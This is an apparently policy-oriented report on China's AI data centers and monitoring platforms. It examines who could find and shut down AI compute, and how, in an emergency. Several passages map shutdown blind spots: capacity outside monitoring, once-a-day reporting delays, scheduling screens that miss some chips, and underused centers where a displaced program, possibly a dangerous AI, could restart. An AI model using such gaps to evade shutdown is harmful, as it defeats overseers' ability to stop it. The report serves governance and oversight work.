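Horinger, in the city of Hohhot, is the Inner Mongolia hub's cluster. Hohhot had 125 EFLOPS of computing capacity by mid-2026, 96 percent of it intelligent computing, according to Lian (2026). That was about 6 percent of the national total. The city aimed to reach 400 EFLOPS by the end of the year.

China Telecom's park is among the oldest sites. The carrier began a large extension there in 2022, and according to China Daily's *Hohhot building Asia's biggest internet data exchange center* (2022), the park was expected to become the largest cloud computing park in China. China Mobile's center, where the carrier trains its own models, is also in Horinger. Many private companies have come too. Volcano Engine and Paratera, a private computing service, both run clusters of more than 10,000 cards in Hohhot, and other clusters there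 use chips from Huawei and the Shanghai designer Enflame.

Huawei's own campus is probably the most powerful of these sites. The company broke ground on almost 400 hectares in October 2023. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove and inferred how much power the computing equipment could draw. They estimated a total of 286 megawatts for four buildings with dense cooling. Three of the four appeared to be running, because one image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower and another showed the blur of turning fans.

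Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate how many chips were inside, assuming that chips reach the racks four months after sale. They estimated about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 because outsiders can't see which chips are in the racks. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity.

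An H100 is rated at about 1 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so the central estimate is roughly 80 EFLOPS. That is about twelve times the capacity of China Mobile's center in the same cluster. It is also more than the 70.8 EFLOPS China Telecom owns nationwide, although the low end of the range would be only half of that. A single private site may therefore matter more to a shutdown than all the computing capacity one state carrier owns.

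Huawei's Horinger campus may be easier to shut down than a state-owned building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists Huawei as the owner of the chips, and Huawei also owns the campus. The company presumably employs or hires the people who can cut the power, and as a cloud provider it can suspend customers' accounts. In a carrier's hall with a private tenant, doing both would take two companies. The state has no shares in Huawei through which to give an internal order, so it would need a legal power or the company's cooperation. Once Huawei agreed, though, it could probably carry out the order itself.

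The satellite method could also help with the last step of a shutdown, checking that the building is idle. If the fans stopped and the vapor disappeared, outsiders would have some evidence of this, but they would have to wait for a clear image and could not tell whether one program had stopped while others continued.

Private companies are still expanding in the region. Epoch AI expects Huawei's campus to grow from 170 megawatts in operation to 351 in early 2028. The private AI company DeepSeek is building a site in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators, according to unnamed insiders cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). In Ulanqab, the private energy company Envision is building a campus called Galaxy for up to 800 megawatts of computing equipment. All four phases of the campus are for two large internet companies,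 according to *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026).

China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in Inner Mongolia and had invested a combined total of more than 200 billion yuan there. If these projects open as planned, the state carriers' share of the hub's machines could well fall, even though the state chose the location.

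### Langfang: 36 data centers near Beijing

Langfang, in Hebei province, is about an hour's drive from Beijing. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026) reports that the city has 36 data centers, which serve Huawei, JD.com and other companies. Langfang is in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub but outside the hub's only designated cluster, Zhangjiakou, which is on the other side of Beijing, so an authority working from a list of the ten clusters would miss all 36 data centers.

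Huawei appears here as a customer. If another company owns the building, Huawei has only logical control, whereas in Horinger it also has physical control. An official who knew only that Huawei was involved would need to find out which kind of site it was before deciding whom to call. Huawei and JD.com could probably name their landlords quickly, but the search for a smaller tenant's landlord might have to start with the 36 operators.

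Administrative borders also complicate a shutdown order in Langfang. Its data centers meet real-time demand from Beijing's internet and technology companies, but Hebei officials have local authority over the buildings. Beijing's city government could pressure a company headquartered there, such as JD.com, but it would need help from Hebei or an order from the central government to send someone to the machine room.

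A mistake would do more harm here than at a site that mainly trains models. A training run can usually resume later from its last saved state, but if a data center in Langfang shut down, people in Beijing could lose a service while they were using it. Officials would have good reason to insist on stopping one program at a time, which would require the tenants' help.

### The 2 trillion yuan plan

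A draft plan for a national network of data centers, costing about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion), would give the carriers a much larger role. Bloomberg reported the plan on June 9, 2026, and The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, carried Reuters' summary. The plan was still at an early stage, and the NDRC was among the agencies drafting it. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the sites and make sure they were connected. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips.

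TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* reports that the money would come mainly from government debt, including very long-term special bonds. The plan would also move the government's target date for a national computing network from 2030 to 2028.

The consultancy Trivium China points out in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that officials had projected total investment of around 2 trillion yuan in January 2025, when three agencies published guidelines for national data infrastructure. It also calls the $295 billion small. Spread over five years, it comes to about $60 billion a year, while the big American cloud companies were on course to spend $760 billion in 2026.

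Trivium is right about the age of the number, and the financing was not new either. Hanso cites a press conference from the same month at which the National Data Administration named central government funds and very long-term bonds as funding sources for the infrastructure. The comparison with American spending is a less convincing measure of size because building is cheaper in China. Tan and colleagues found that the first phase of the Galaxy campus cost a fifth of what it would in the United States. But chips make up much of the cost of an AI data center, and cheap construction does little to reduce their price.

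Neither point addresses who would operate the sites, the part of Bloomberg's report that matters most for a shutdown. If private companies spent most of the two trillion yuan, control would stay much as it is, but if the money went to sites that the carriers run, the state as shareholder could order far more hardware shut down.

### What the government has adopted since

Nine days after Bloomberg's report, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play a decisive role in building the network, while the commission would coordinate and provide guidance, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). A government planning to hand most of the network to two state firms would be unlikely to introduce the plan this way. Market forces could still leave the carriers a large role, since they are companies with their own customers and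 shareholders.

In September MIIT set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030 in its five-year plan for the information and communications industry. The plan calls for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, presumably including phone and fiber networks as well as data centers. The target is almost four times the 2,592 EFLOPS that China had at the end of September. Reaching it by 2030 would take growth of about 37 percent a year. Capacity grew 177 percent in the year to June 2026, so China could reach the target early.

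MIIT also wants more chip clusters with at least 10,000 cards, including some with 100,000 or more. A cluster of 100,000 cards would be five times the size of China Mobile's in Hohhot. If new capacity comes mainly in units this large, an authority will have fewer sites to shut down for each EFLOPS it wants to stop, whoever owns the buildings.

In October the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission issued a national plan for digital development up to 2030. According to 第一财经's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026), the plan calls for building the national computing network faster and developing computing, electricity and communications together. Like MIIT's target, the plan covers how much to build and where. As reported, neither measure assigns the new sites to the carriers or takes existing ones away from private companies.

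If the government adopted Bloomberg's version and the carriers operated all the computing capacity it funded, they would have roughly 40 percent of the national total in 2030, compared with at most 13 percent now. This rough estimate is based on Huawei's working buildings in Horinger, which Epoch AI estimates had a capital cost of $6.4 billion for about 80 EFLOPS. At that price, $295 billion would buy about 3,700 EFLOPS, roughly half of what China still has to add to reach 9,800. The estimate assumes that the carriers' only other capacity would be the 276.5 EFLOPS they reported in June. Falling chip prices would raise their share, while spending on cables or on sites run by other operators would lower it.

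Under such a plan the carriers' staff would have physical control over a large part of the country's new AI hardware. They would also have logical control, but only where the carriers sold the capacity through their own clouds instead of renting whole halls to companies like ByteDance or Alibaba.

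## City and county computing centers and the companies that run them

Local governments own AI computing centers through companies that may have few engineers. These companies buy the machines from vendors and can hire other firms to look after them, so an order to shut down a center may have to pass from officials to the owner, then to a contractor, and sometimes to the vendor.

### From a government plan to a running center

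A local center usually begins with a government plan. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, called for more computing power for AI companies in its action plan for 2024 and 2025. In Wuhan, the city government started an AI computing center, and a development zone known as Optics Valley carried out the project, according to China Daily (2022). A member of the center's staff hoped it would become a public resource like water, electricity and gas.

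A local state company then takes ownership, or sets up a project company to hold that one center. Bonds may pay for the construction, or the building contractor may advance the cost and be repaid later by the owner. The coastal city of Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province, also encourages banks to offer "computing loans". Under the city's AI policy of August 2025, banks count computing equipment when they assess a borrower, and they base the credit limit on the length and value of the borrower's service contracts. Lenders and unpaid contractors have no access to the machine room, but they could lose money if the center stops earning. The owner would therefore have good reason to ask how long a shutdown will last and who will cover the loss.

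A center that loses money may also change hands. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review's Caiwei Chen reported that investors were trying to sell new data centers below market price. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), a summary of her article, quotes Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the RAND Corporation, who thought the government would probably take over the management of such centers and pass them to more capable operators. If he was right, lists of owners and operators made when the centers opened are now partly out of date.

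After the vendor delivers the chips, the owner still needs it for repairs, software updates and spare parts. The owner can run the center day to day with its own staff or bring in a carrier, the vendor or an independent contractor. Press reports on local centers rarely explain this arrangement, but procurement documents sometimes describe it in detail.

### Longgang's machines in Guizhou

The best evidence comes from Longgang, where a local company has built the Shenzhen (East) AI Industry Public Service Platform. For the platform's second phase, the company published a request for quotes from firms to run a cluster of 128 GPU servers. The district paid for the servers to help AI companies in Longgang, although they are in Gui'an, in Guizhou province. The request is undated and the eventual contract may differ, but it shows how the owner meant to divide the work.

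Each server probably has eight cards, as the owner specified for a spare server, which would make 1,024 cards in all. At the spare's minimum rating of 4.5 PFLOPS a card, the cluster would reach about 4.6 EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS). On paper, this is more than two thirds of the capacity of China Mobile's Hohhot center, with about a twentieth of the cards. The cards are probably Nvidia's, because the network switches are Nvidia's and the contractor's engineers have to adapt customers' programs to Nvidia's CUDA software.

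The owner asked for a team of at least 18 people:

| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Project manager | 1 |
| Senior cluster experts | 2 |
| Senior engineers for computing equipment, software and networks | 3 |
| Engineers on shift at the data center | 9 |
| Support engineers at customers' offices | 3 |

The nine shift engineers are supposed to cover three shifts a day, with three people on each. That makes 63 individual shifts a week, or seven per engineer, so nobody could take a day off. If engineers worked five days a week, the contractor would need 13 of them. Unless it hired more than the minimum, some shifts would have fewer than three engineers.

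These engineers do almost everything a shutdown would require. They switch servers on, install operating systems, set up the separate network for managing the hardware, and open and close customers' accounts. They also maintain the bastion hosts, the gateway computers administrators must log in through, and assign each user's role and permissions there. The bastion hosts record administrators' screens so the owner can later find out who made a mistake. After a shutdown, the same recordings could help an inspector check who did what.

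The owner still controls access. Engineers are expected to respond to the most serious faults within five minutes, but the five minutes start only after the owner has formally notified the contractor's designated manager and opened the necessary permissions. In an emergency at night, three engineers could be on site but unable to act until someone in Shenzhen found the person who could authorize them. The owner could avoid this delay by granting emergency permissions in advance.

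As in the carriers' clouds, customers that rent whole servers run their own programs on them. A program that was already running could continue after the contractor closed the customer's remote login, so the engineers would have to shut down the servers to be sure of stopping it. They would know which servers to shut down because the contractor records the machines and accounts it gives each customer and sends customers regular usage reports.

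An outside authority would have to get this information from the owner or the contractor. The owner treats the equipment, users, contracts and supply chain as confidential, and the contractor must do the same. Guizhou officials might know that the building contains a large cluster without knowing who rents it. Longgang officials could ask their own company, but the people who would have to act are in another province and work for someone else.

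### The same platform's fourth phase

The platform's fourth phase is much smaller and uses different hardware. The specification lists ten AI servers, each with eight AI processors and four Chinese-made central processors. The servers would provide about 22 PFLOPS at the minimum speed of 280 trillion operations a second per AI processor, or half a percent of the second phase's capacity. The customer will choose where in Shenzhen to install them. The customer appears to be part of the government, since the contractor has to help write rules for government use of AI computing.

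The contractor has to provide at least eight people and a 24-hour help desk. Either the owner or its customer can manage the team, so two organizations could give it instructions. The contractor also has to report underused machines, calculate how much of its allocation each government office uses, and press the offices that fall short. This gives the owner much better information about use than a center that only counts full racks would have, though the reports would not show what a busy program is doing.

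The contractor needs advance approval for any major change to the service. It has to study the likely effects, then submit an application and a plan to the owner or the customer. It can face financial penalties if a service is unreachable for more than a minute, so a contractor told by phone to switch everything off would want the order in writing. The penalties don't apply when policy, law or the contract requires a suspension, so with a formal order the contractor could stop the machines without breaking its agreement.

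The company behind the platform is probably Longgang's urban investment group. In a specification for consulting services, the buyer refers to 7,200 PFLOPS that the group has already built. The consultants would advise on chip selection, cluster design, scheduling and maintenance, and would carry out a mid-term assessment of all 7,200 PFLOPS. They would also study a possible joint computing site with Kashgar, in the far west of Xinjiang. For two storage expansions, the platform's owner wanted another outside firm to manage the construction.

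Hiring specialists is a sensible way for a district company to enter a new business, but much of the knowledge needed to stop the machines safely would be with people on short contracts. The contract for the second phase runs for a year and can be renewed at most twice. If a new contractor takes over, the owner has to transfer passwords, network diagrams and customer records, and officials' emergency contacts from the year before may be out of date.

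### Siming, Wenzhou, Wuhan and Wuhu

The Siming Intelligent Computing Center in Xiamen, Fujian province, is a joint project of a district government bureau and China Mobile's Xiamen branch. The Fujian Provincial Government puts the center's capacity at more than 2,200 PFLOPS, out of 2,660 for all public computing in the city. This includes "self-built and integrated resources". The integrated resources may belong to other organizations and be located in other buildings, like the outside machines in China Telecom's total.

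China Mobile's branch is the obvious candidate to run Siming's own machines, since it has technicians in the city and the district bureau is a government office. If it does, the branch or its contractor would have people on site and hold the administrator's credentials. An order to the center could then come from the district government or through China Mobile's chain of command. The center also offers AI models as a service, as China Telecom does through TokenHub.

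Records from Xiamen's subsidy programs could help officials find the customers. The city and district pay up to 60 percent of companies' computing costs, and a voucher program refunds a further 10 percent to companies that spend at least 50,000 yuan a year. To pay these subsidies, officials need to know who bought computing and how much it cost. The records would cover only customers that apply, and someone who wanted to hide a program would be unlikely to do so.

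In Wenzhou, a city company has a larger role. CAICT reports that Wenzhou Data Group put the city's AI computing center into service. The company also shares responsibility with the city's data bureau for computing vouchers and a local scheduling platform. It therefore probably knows more about the center's customers than a company that only owns the equipment, and it may hold the highest level of access itself. It is less clear whether its own employees work in the machine room, since it could have hired a contractor, as Longgang's company did.

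Wenzhou Data Group and two partners also sell access to AI models based on DeepSeek's. Customers can rent a model, have one adjusted to their needs, or install a private copy. A private copy running on a customer's own machines would keep working if the city's center were shut down.

The city is planning on a much larger scale. China Securities Journal's *观瓯江新潮* (2026) describes a group of computing sites under construction around a center for about 50,000 cards, two and a half times as many as China Mobile has in Hohhot. An official at the city's investment promotion bureau said a direct supply of green electricity could cut the price of power from 0.58 to 0.17 yuan per kilowatt-hour. In Longwan district, a waste incineration company hopes to supply power directly to a computing center. The 50,000-card center would be among the country's largest. The city can manage a small site with a few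 engineers, but it will need a far more capable operator for this one.

Wuhan has one of the oldest public AI computing centers in China. It opened in May 2021 with 100 PFLOPS and had 400 by November 2025. Synced's *Huawei’s AI Computing Center in Wuhan Begins Operation* (2021) treats it as Huawei's center, while China Daily credits the city government and Optics Valley. Both could be right if Huawei supplied the technology for a public project, but neither account establishes who employs the staff. China Services Info's *Wuhan computing centers serve industries* (2023) names the operation manager, Chen Bin, but not his employer, which could be Huawei, a local state company or a separate operating firm.

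Someone in Wuhan's city government could probably find out who runs the city's computing center with one phone call. A central authority would have to make that call for each of several hundred local centers. Huawei would be worth contacting whoever runs the center, because its engineers know the chips and management software. They may also have remote access for support, although a careful owner would enable it only when there was a fault to repair.

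Wuhu's government prefers to let other organizations build and own most computing assets. This saves the city money and spares it the risk of owning outdated chips. But the city has no company of its own to instruct in a building like China Mobile's B02, so it would have to rely on its regulatory powers or the carrier's cooperation.

| Site | Owner or public sponsor | Staff on site | Administrator access |
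|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang, second phase | District company | Outside contractor | Contractor, with the owner's permission; customers on the servers they rent |
| Siming | District bureau and China Mobile's branch | Probably the branch or its contractor | Probably the branch, except on integrated machines |
| Wenzhou | City government and its data company | Data company or a contractor | Probably the data company |
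| Wuhan | City government and Optics Valley | Employer unclear | Unclear; Huawei may have support access |
| Wuhu, building B02 | China Mobile | Carrier's staff or ZTE | Tenants on their own servers |

The Longgang row describes the owner's plan, and much of the rest of the table is inference. Even so, a local government can clearly own a center without having its own staff run it. Siming and Wenzhou look easier for officials to reach than Longgang's second phase, because the likely operator is state-owned and in the same city as the officials.

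### How much of the capacity is in use

CAICT found in November 2025 that the load on AI computing facilities varied widely, and that centers led by local governments or state investment companies were the worst at turning their capacity into useful work. It blamed a habit of prioritizing construction over operation, though it thought this was changing.

Some local centers are heavily used. The AI supercomputing center in Ningbo, another port in Zhejiang, has reported a utilization rate above 80 percent since it opened in January 2023. It has served over 40 organizations and run more than 10,000 jobs. A center in Lichuan, a county-level city in the mountains of Hubei, filled more than 80 percent of its capacity within three months of going online. CAICT presents both as models, so they are probably far above average.

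Others are still at least half empty. In July 2026 The Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, described a computing park that was about 30 percent in use, with use of its mixed Chinese-made chips below 20 percent. The low figure for mixed chips makes sense because a customer that has prepared its program for one company's chips may have to rewrite parts of it for another's, and will usually pay more for machines that already run it.

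The most pessimistic figure is an older one from Chen's March 2025 article, which cited Chinese reports that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources were unused. AIwire's summary says that local officials had announced more than 500 centers by 2024 and that at least 150 had been completed. Many investors had little experience with AI and wanted subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans. They had planned to rent out chips for training large models, but smaller companies gave up on training their own after DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could use. Demand moved toward running models for users, and many of the new sites were too far from the big cities for that.

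*Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in an Australian think tank's The Strategist, reports utilization rates as low as 20 to 30 percent at some data centers in western China. The government wanted at least 60 percent, and it told cities not to build new large data centers if their existing ones were less than half used. Xi Jinping asked local officials whether every province really had to develop AI and computing power.

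These older figures are a poor guide to the country in late 2026. National capacity has more than tripled since mid-2025, and the two carriers that publish utilization rates report that more than 90 percent of their AI computing is in use. The park covered by the Economic Observer suggests that capacity still sits idle in some places, particularly where the owner bought chips that few customers want.

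The percentages also measure different things. Lichuan's "fill rate" probably means the share of capacity that customers have taken, while Ningbo's rate may reflect how much the machines run. The difference matters for a shutdown because the operator can switch off an unrented server without asking anyone, but a customer who has rented a server and left it idle can start a program there at any moment.

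### Idle machines and small centers

Idle machines are the easiest to stop because no customer loses a service, no training run has to save its state, and the owner loses little income. At the park that The Economic Observer described, an operator that knew which 70 percent was idle could power it down as a precaution while officials decided what to do about the rest. This would also leave fewer spare machines on which a program could restart.

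Idle machines make a shutdown elsewhere harder if their operator leaves them on. Someone who loses access to a carrier's cloud could find replacement machines at a struggling local center, perhaps at a discount. An owner with loans to repay and most of its capacity unsold will welcome almost any new customer and may not ask many questions about what the customer wants to run.

According to CAICT, training a large general-purpose model takes a cluster of around 10,000 cards, but centers with a few hundred PFLOPS can adjust smaller models or run finished ones. Lichuan's center offers every version of DeepSeek's model. Wuhan's center has 400 PFLOPS, about 1/6,500 of the national total. A halt on the largest training runs would not need to cover it or most centers like it, but a search for running copies of a dangerous program would.

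That search is slow because the centers have many owners. The 150 or more centers finished by 2024 alone could involve 150 local companies with different contractors and records. The records may be good. Dalian's AI computing center, for example, has opened 229 main accounts, one for each of the 174 research teams and 55 companies it has served. An operator with such a list can quickly tell officials who its customers are, but it would have more trouble saying which member of a research team started a particular program.

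### Thin staffing, vendors and mixed chips

A few people can switch off a whole center. The three engineers on a shift in Gui'an could probably shut down all 128 servers within minutes over the hardware management network, or cut the power by hand if that failed. They would need more skill to stop one customer's program and leave the others running, particularly if it was spread over many servers, and the two cluster experts and three senior engineers might be asleep or in another city. The Strategist lists a shortage of skilled and reliable operators among the weaknesses of China's data centers, and a remote site with few customers is unlikely to attract the best operators.

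Tired or inexperienced staff would have good reason to switch off everything if officials pressed them to act quickly. That may be acceptable at a half-empty center, but at one with dozens of customers, such as Ningbo's, it would stop research and services unrelated to the order.

Manufacturers matter most when something goes wrong. In Gui'an, Nvidia made the main network switches, Inspur the storage servers, and Huawei the bastion hosts and firewalls. The contractor has to keep spare parts for this equipment, but how quickly it can repair some faults depends on what the manufacturers have promised. It wouldn't need the manufacturers for an ordinary shutdown. But if officials suspected someone had tampered with the management software, the contractor might have to ask the manufacturer whether the information on its screens was correct.

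This dependence is riskier when the vendor is abroad or no longer supplies the product. Longgang's company excused its parts suppliers from warranty obligations they could not meet because of trade disputes or export controls, which suggests it saw the risk. Chinese chips reduce this problem, and governments have been paying customers and operators to use them. Wenzhou covers up to 30 percent of the cost of computing it classes as homegrown, against 10 percent for other computing. Since November 2025, some data centers that use Chinese chips have been able to get up to half off their electricity.

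During the change from foreign to Chinese chips, however, many owners will have both. Each manufacturer has its own drivers, programs for measuring load and way of reporting faults. The equipment and software list for the Gui'an cluster includes a separate item for adapting the operating and monitoring platforms to a new type of GPU card. Until someone does that work, the platforms may show new cards incorrectly or omit them.

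An operator with several kinds of chips could therefore see on its main screen that every job had ended when some were still running. To be sure, it would have to check each manufacturer's software separately or read the electricity meters on the racks. A server running a heavy AI job draws much more power than an idle one, whoever made the chips. A technician can't identify the program from the meter readings, but can use them to decide which rack to check next.

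## National monitoring and scheduling platforms

Carriers and cities have their own software for assigning jobs to machines, and the central government wants to connect these systems into one network. Two agencies are building national platforms for this. Both platforms can show officials how much computing power is available across much of the country and how much of it is in use, but there is little sign that either can stop a program at a site that someone else runs. In most cases, only a cloud or data center's own software can do that.

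### The Pengcheng platform and the ministry's platform

Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen hosts a test platform for monitoring and scheduling computing nationwide. According to MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up the lab in 2018 to pool resources for advanced research. The lab also leads China Computing Net, a project with Huawei to link AI computing centers and supercomputers that use different kinds of chips. The National Data Administration, which coordinates the East Data West Computing program, publishes figures on how much computing the test platform covers.

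MIIT promotes a different system, the China Computing Power Platform, which collects data from provincial platforms. Ten provincial-level regions had connected theirs by August 2025, and all 31 had done so by September 2026, according to 新华网's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026). The report credits the whole industry, under the ministry's guidance, and names no operator. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, explained the platform on state television, so the institute may well help run it. The platform's marketplace has more than 10,000 registered business users and some 2,000 computing products from over 200 providers.

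The ministry is also setting up interconnection nodes that let customers in one region find and use machines in another. There is one national node, and by mid-2026 the government had approved 17 regional ones.

MERICS warned that infighting between agencies could make investment in the national network fragmented and wasteful. Because the platforms overlap, an official trying to find and shut down a program might have to search two sets of records. It is unclear whether the platforms exchange data.

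The government's main reason for building these platforms is economic. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains that the network should send work to underused data centers. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, so the country has to get more out of the hardware it already has.

### How a site joins and gets work

*国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a plan for building the interconnection nodes, gives the most detailed description of how a computing center joins. The Shanghai government has posted it online. To sell a local center's spare capacity through a regional node, its owner registers with the node's service center, which verifies the applicant. The node assigns the capacity a unique identifier and files it with the national node. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (April 2026) compares this identifier to a web address. The identifier encodes what kind of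 machines the center has, where they are and how to reach them.

The center then connects its software to the node through a standard interface, so the node can read the center's capacity. A gateway sends operating data to a separate monitoring system, and the regional node reports the data to the national node.

Once the center offers its capacity, a customer can submit a request to the node, which searches for suitable machines and a network route. A company registered as a reseller or scheduler passes the job to the center and makes sure it runs. This company may be a cloud provider, a carrier or the node's own operator. A China Mobile product manager quoted in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) says the choice of site should depend on how urgent the job is, what the customer can pay and which chips the program needs.

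CAICT describes the card-hour, the use of one accelerator card for one hour, as a standard unit of trade. A customer that uses 100 cards for ten hours would pay for 1,000 card-hours. But in April 2026 the industry was still working on common rules for measurement and settlement, so how the center gets paid probably depends on the platform and the contract.

The node plan sets no joining fee, no deadline for existing sites and no penalty for staying out. MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划*, the 2025 action plan behind the nodes, does set dates. Leading computing companies should connect their public computing resources by 2026, and most public computing in the country should follow by 2028.

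"Public" probably means capacity that outside customers can rent. If so, a company that trains models on its own machines could stay out of the system even after 2028. DeepSeek could do this with its planned cluster of 160,000 Huawei accelerators if it keeps the cluster for its own models. A halt on large training runs would have to cover sites like this.

Joining also takes technical work. Wang and Wu report that a national standards committee has released nine technical documents so that sites with different hardware can work under one scheduling system. A center that uses chips from several manufacturers has to convert each one's data into a common format, so older sites with mixed chips will probably be the slowest to connect.

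### Why the monitored share fell

At the end of March 2026, the Pengcheng platform monitored 1,370 EFLOPS, about 72 percent of the national total, according to CGTN. By late July its share had fallen to 58 percent, even though it monitored slightly more computing power. The July figures come from an official press conference reported in *已有140万PFLOPS智能算力接入全国一体化算力网试验验证平台* (王, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Monitored (EFLOPS) | National total (EFLOPS) | Share |
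|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | 1,370 | 1,882 | About 72% |
| Late July | 1,400 | 2,400 | 58% |
| Late August | 1,450 | Not given | Unknown |

The August figure comes from the National Data Administration, as reported in 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). An online summary, *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, gives the same 1,450 EFLOPS alongside a national total of 2,450 EFLOPS for July, which would make the share 59 percent. The agency's August statement confirms the monitored amount but not that total. The press conference figures are better evidence, and they give almost the same share.

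The share fell because companies installed machines much faster than the platform added them. Between the end of March and late July, the national total rose by about 518 EFLOPS and the monitored amount by 30, or about 6 EFLOPS for every 100 added nationally. The national total was already rising quickly before then. It grew from 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), to 1,882 by the end of March.

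Some of the drop may come from differences in counting. MIIT reported a total of 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, and reaching 2,400 within a month would have required growth about twice as fast as in the spring. If capacity grew steadily between the ministry's June and September totals, it would have been about 2,320 in late July, and the monitored share would have been 60 percent, still a large fall from 72 percent.

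Unmonitored capacity roughly doubled in four months, from about 510 EFLOPS to 1,000. If each card provided as much computing power as the average card in China Mobile's Hohhot center, 1,000 EFLOPS would require about three million cards.

Much of this capacity is in the hubs. They had more than 80 percent of the national total in July, or at least 1,920 EFLOPS. Even if every monitored machine were in a hub, the platform would have missed at least 520 EFLOPS in the hubs. Wang and Wu report that the platform covers the ten clusters and some places outside the hubs. Sites in a hub but outside its clusters, like the 36 data centers in Langfang, may therefore account for part of the gap. New sites not yet connected probably account for more.

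MIIT's claim to cover all 31 provincial-level regions is harder to interpret, because a region counts as connected once its platform is connected, regardless of how many of its sites report to that platform. The ministry says the system has collected billions of monitoring records, so data are arriving, but the number of records doesn't show what share of the machines they cover.

In April, CAICT put capacity with identifiers at over 100 EFLOPS. If the actual figure was close to 100, that was a little more than 5 percent of the national total.

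### Seeing the load and the customer

A platform could help with a shutdown by showing how busy the machines are, showing whose jobs are running, refusing new jobs, or stopping jobs already under way. It can have one of these powers without the others.

The Pengcheng platform clearly monitors computing capacity. Deng Qing, who directs the lab's work with partners on the network, told Wang and Wu that it provides real-time data on where that capacity is, its workload and how much is in use. Her description does not mention customers or their programs.

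A city platform can collect more data on customers than Deng describes. Xiamen's interface specification of November 2025 requires computing centers to send the city's scheduling platform a list of every accelerator card, with its brand, model, speed and server. They also send each customer's name and organization code, the amount of computing the customer rents and how much of that is on Nvidia or Chinese chips. For each customer, they report hourly readings that include GPU utilization and GPU memory use.

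An official could use these records to find every customer in Xiamen whose GPUs had been more than 90 percent busy all night. This would be a good way to look for a large training run. But the readings cannot show what a program does, and if the customer is a reseller, someone else may have started it.

Timing is a bigger problem in an emergency. Centers report customers' use once a day, so a program that started in the morning might not appear in the city's records until that night or the next day. The specification also includes a figure for the center's current GPU use, but defines it as the share of capacity that customers have rented, whether or not they are using it.

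More frequent monitoring is technically possible. A draft standard from Guangxi, dated April 2026, calls for readings of GPU load at least once a minute, along with each job's type, priority, running time and status. The draft cites a 2026 MIIT notice on automated monitoring, which suggests that the ministry wants sites to report automatically. However, the draft is a weak guide to national practice, because its publisher is a federation of e-commerce companies and its English title mistakenly refers to clinical examinations.

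The draft also recommends that platforms collect data from machines they don't own through an interface rather than by installing software on them, to avoid disturbing customers' work. A platform connected this way can monitor a job but cannot end it.

The monitoring system in the national node plan should receive real-time information from computing centers, schedulers and application providers. That information could include customers' names, but the plan does not list the data fields.

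### Refusing a new job

The operator of a scheduling platform can refuse jobs that customers submit through it. Under the node plan, a computing center needs an identifier before it can offer capacity, and a reseller has to register before it can place jobs. The node could presumably suspend an identifier or a registration, although the plan only describes how to grant them.

Provincial communications administrations, the telecom regulator's local offices, build the identifier and monitoring systems for regional nodes. Companies build the service center and the systems that gather and select capacity, and the regulator and local industry officials organize that work. Under this division, the regulator would run the monitoring and registration systems, while companies would handle the computing jobs.

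According to CAICT, Shanghai has gone further by requiring companies that run scheduling platforms to file their service with the authorities as a new line of business, and by using safety monitoring to bring computing centers into the system. The filings would at least give officials a list of platforms to contact if they wanted to stop a customer from renting computing.

Refusing jobs affects only customers who come through the platform. A center that loses its identifier can still rent machines to customers who contact it directly.

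### Stopping a running job

CAICT's best example of a platform that can do more than monitor is a pilot in Sichuan linking the province's interconnection platform to China Mobile's cloud. The carrier first labeled its computing resources in the province and installed a gateway so the platform could monitor their capacity and use, which CAICT calls shallow access. For the public cloud, the partners then added deep access, which also lets the platform open and cancel resources.

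Canceling a rented machine normally ends whatever is running on it. Deep access therefore probably lets the platform stop jobs, although its purpose is to let customers order and return machines. CAICT does not say whether the platform's staff can cancel a machine against the customer's wishes, or whether officials have ever asked them to.

The pilot is also tiny, covering over 540 PFLOPS, or about 0.03 percent of the national total in March. CAICT mentions deep access only for the public cloud. More than ten customers, including a logistics company, had ordered computing through the pilot.

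The scheduler inside a data center has much more control. Under a standard from the Sichuan Communications Society, which China Mobile's Sichuan branch helped write, it should be able to move a job to other machines, change the job's priority or give its machines to a more important job. It should also switch off idle servers automatically when demand is low.

These functions would let an operator end a job without cutting the power. If there were no simple cancel command, the operator could give another job higher priority so that it took over the machines. The first job might then wait in the queue and restart when machines became free, so the operator would also have to remove it from the queue.

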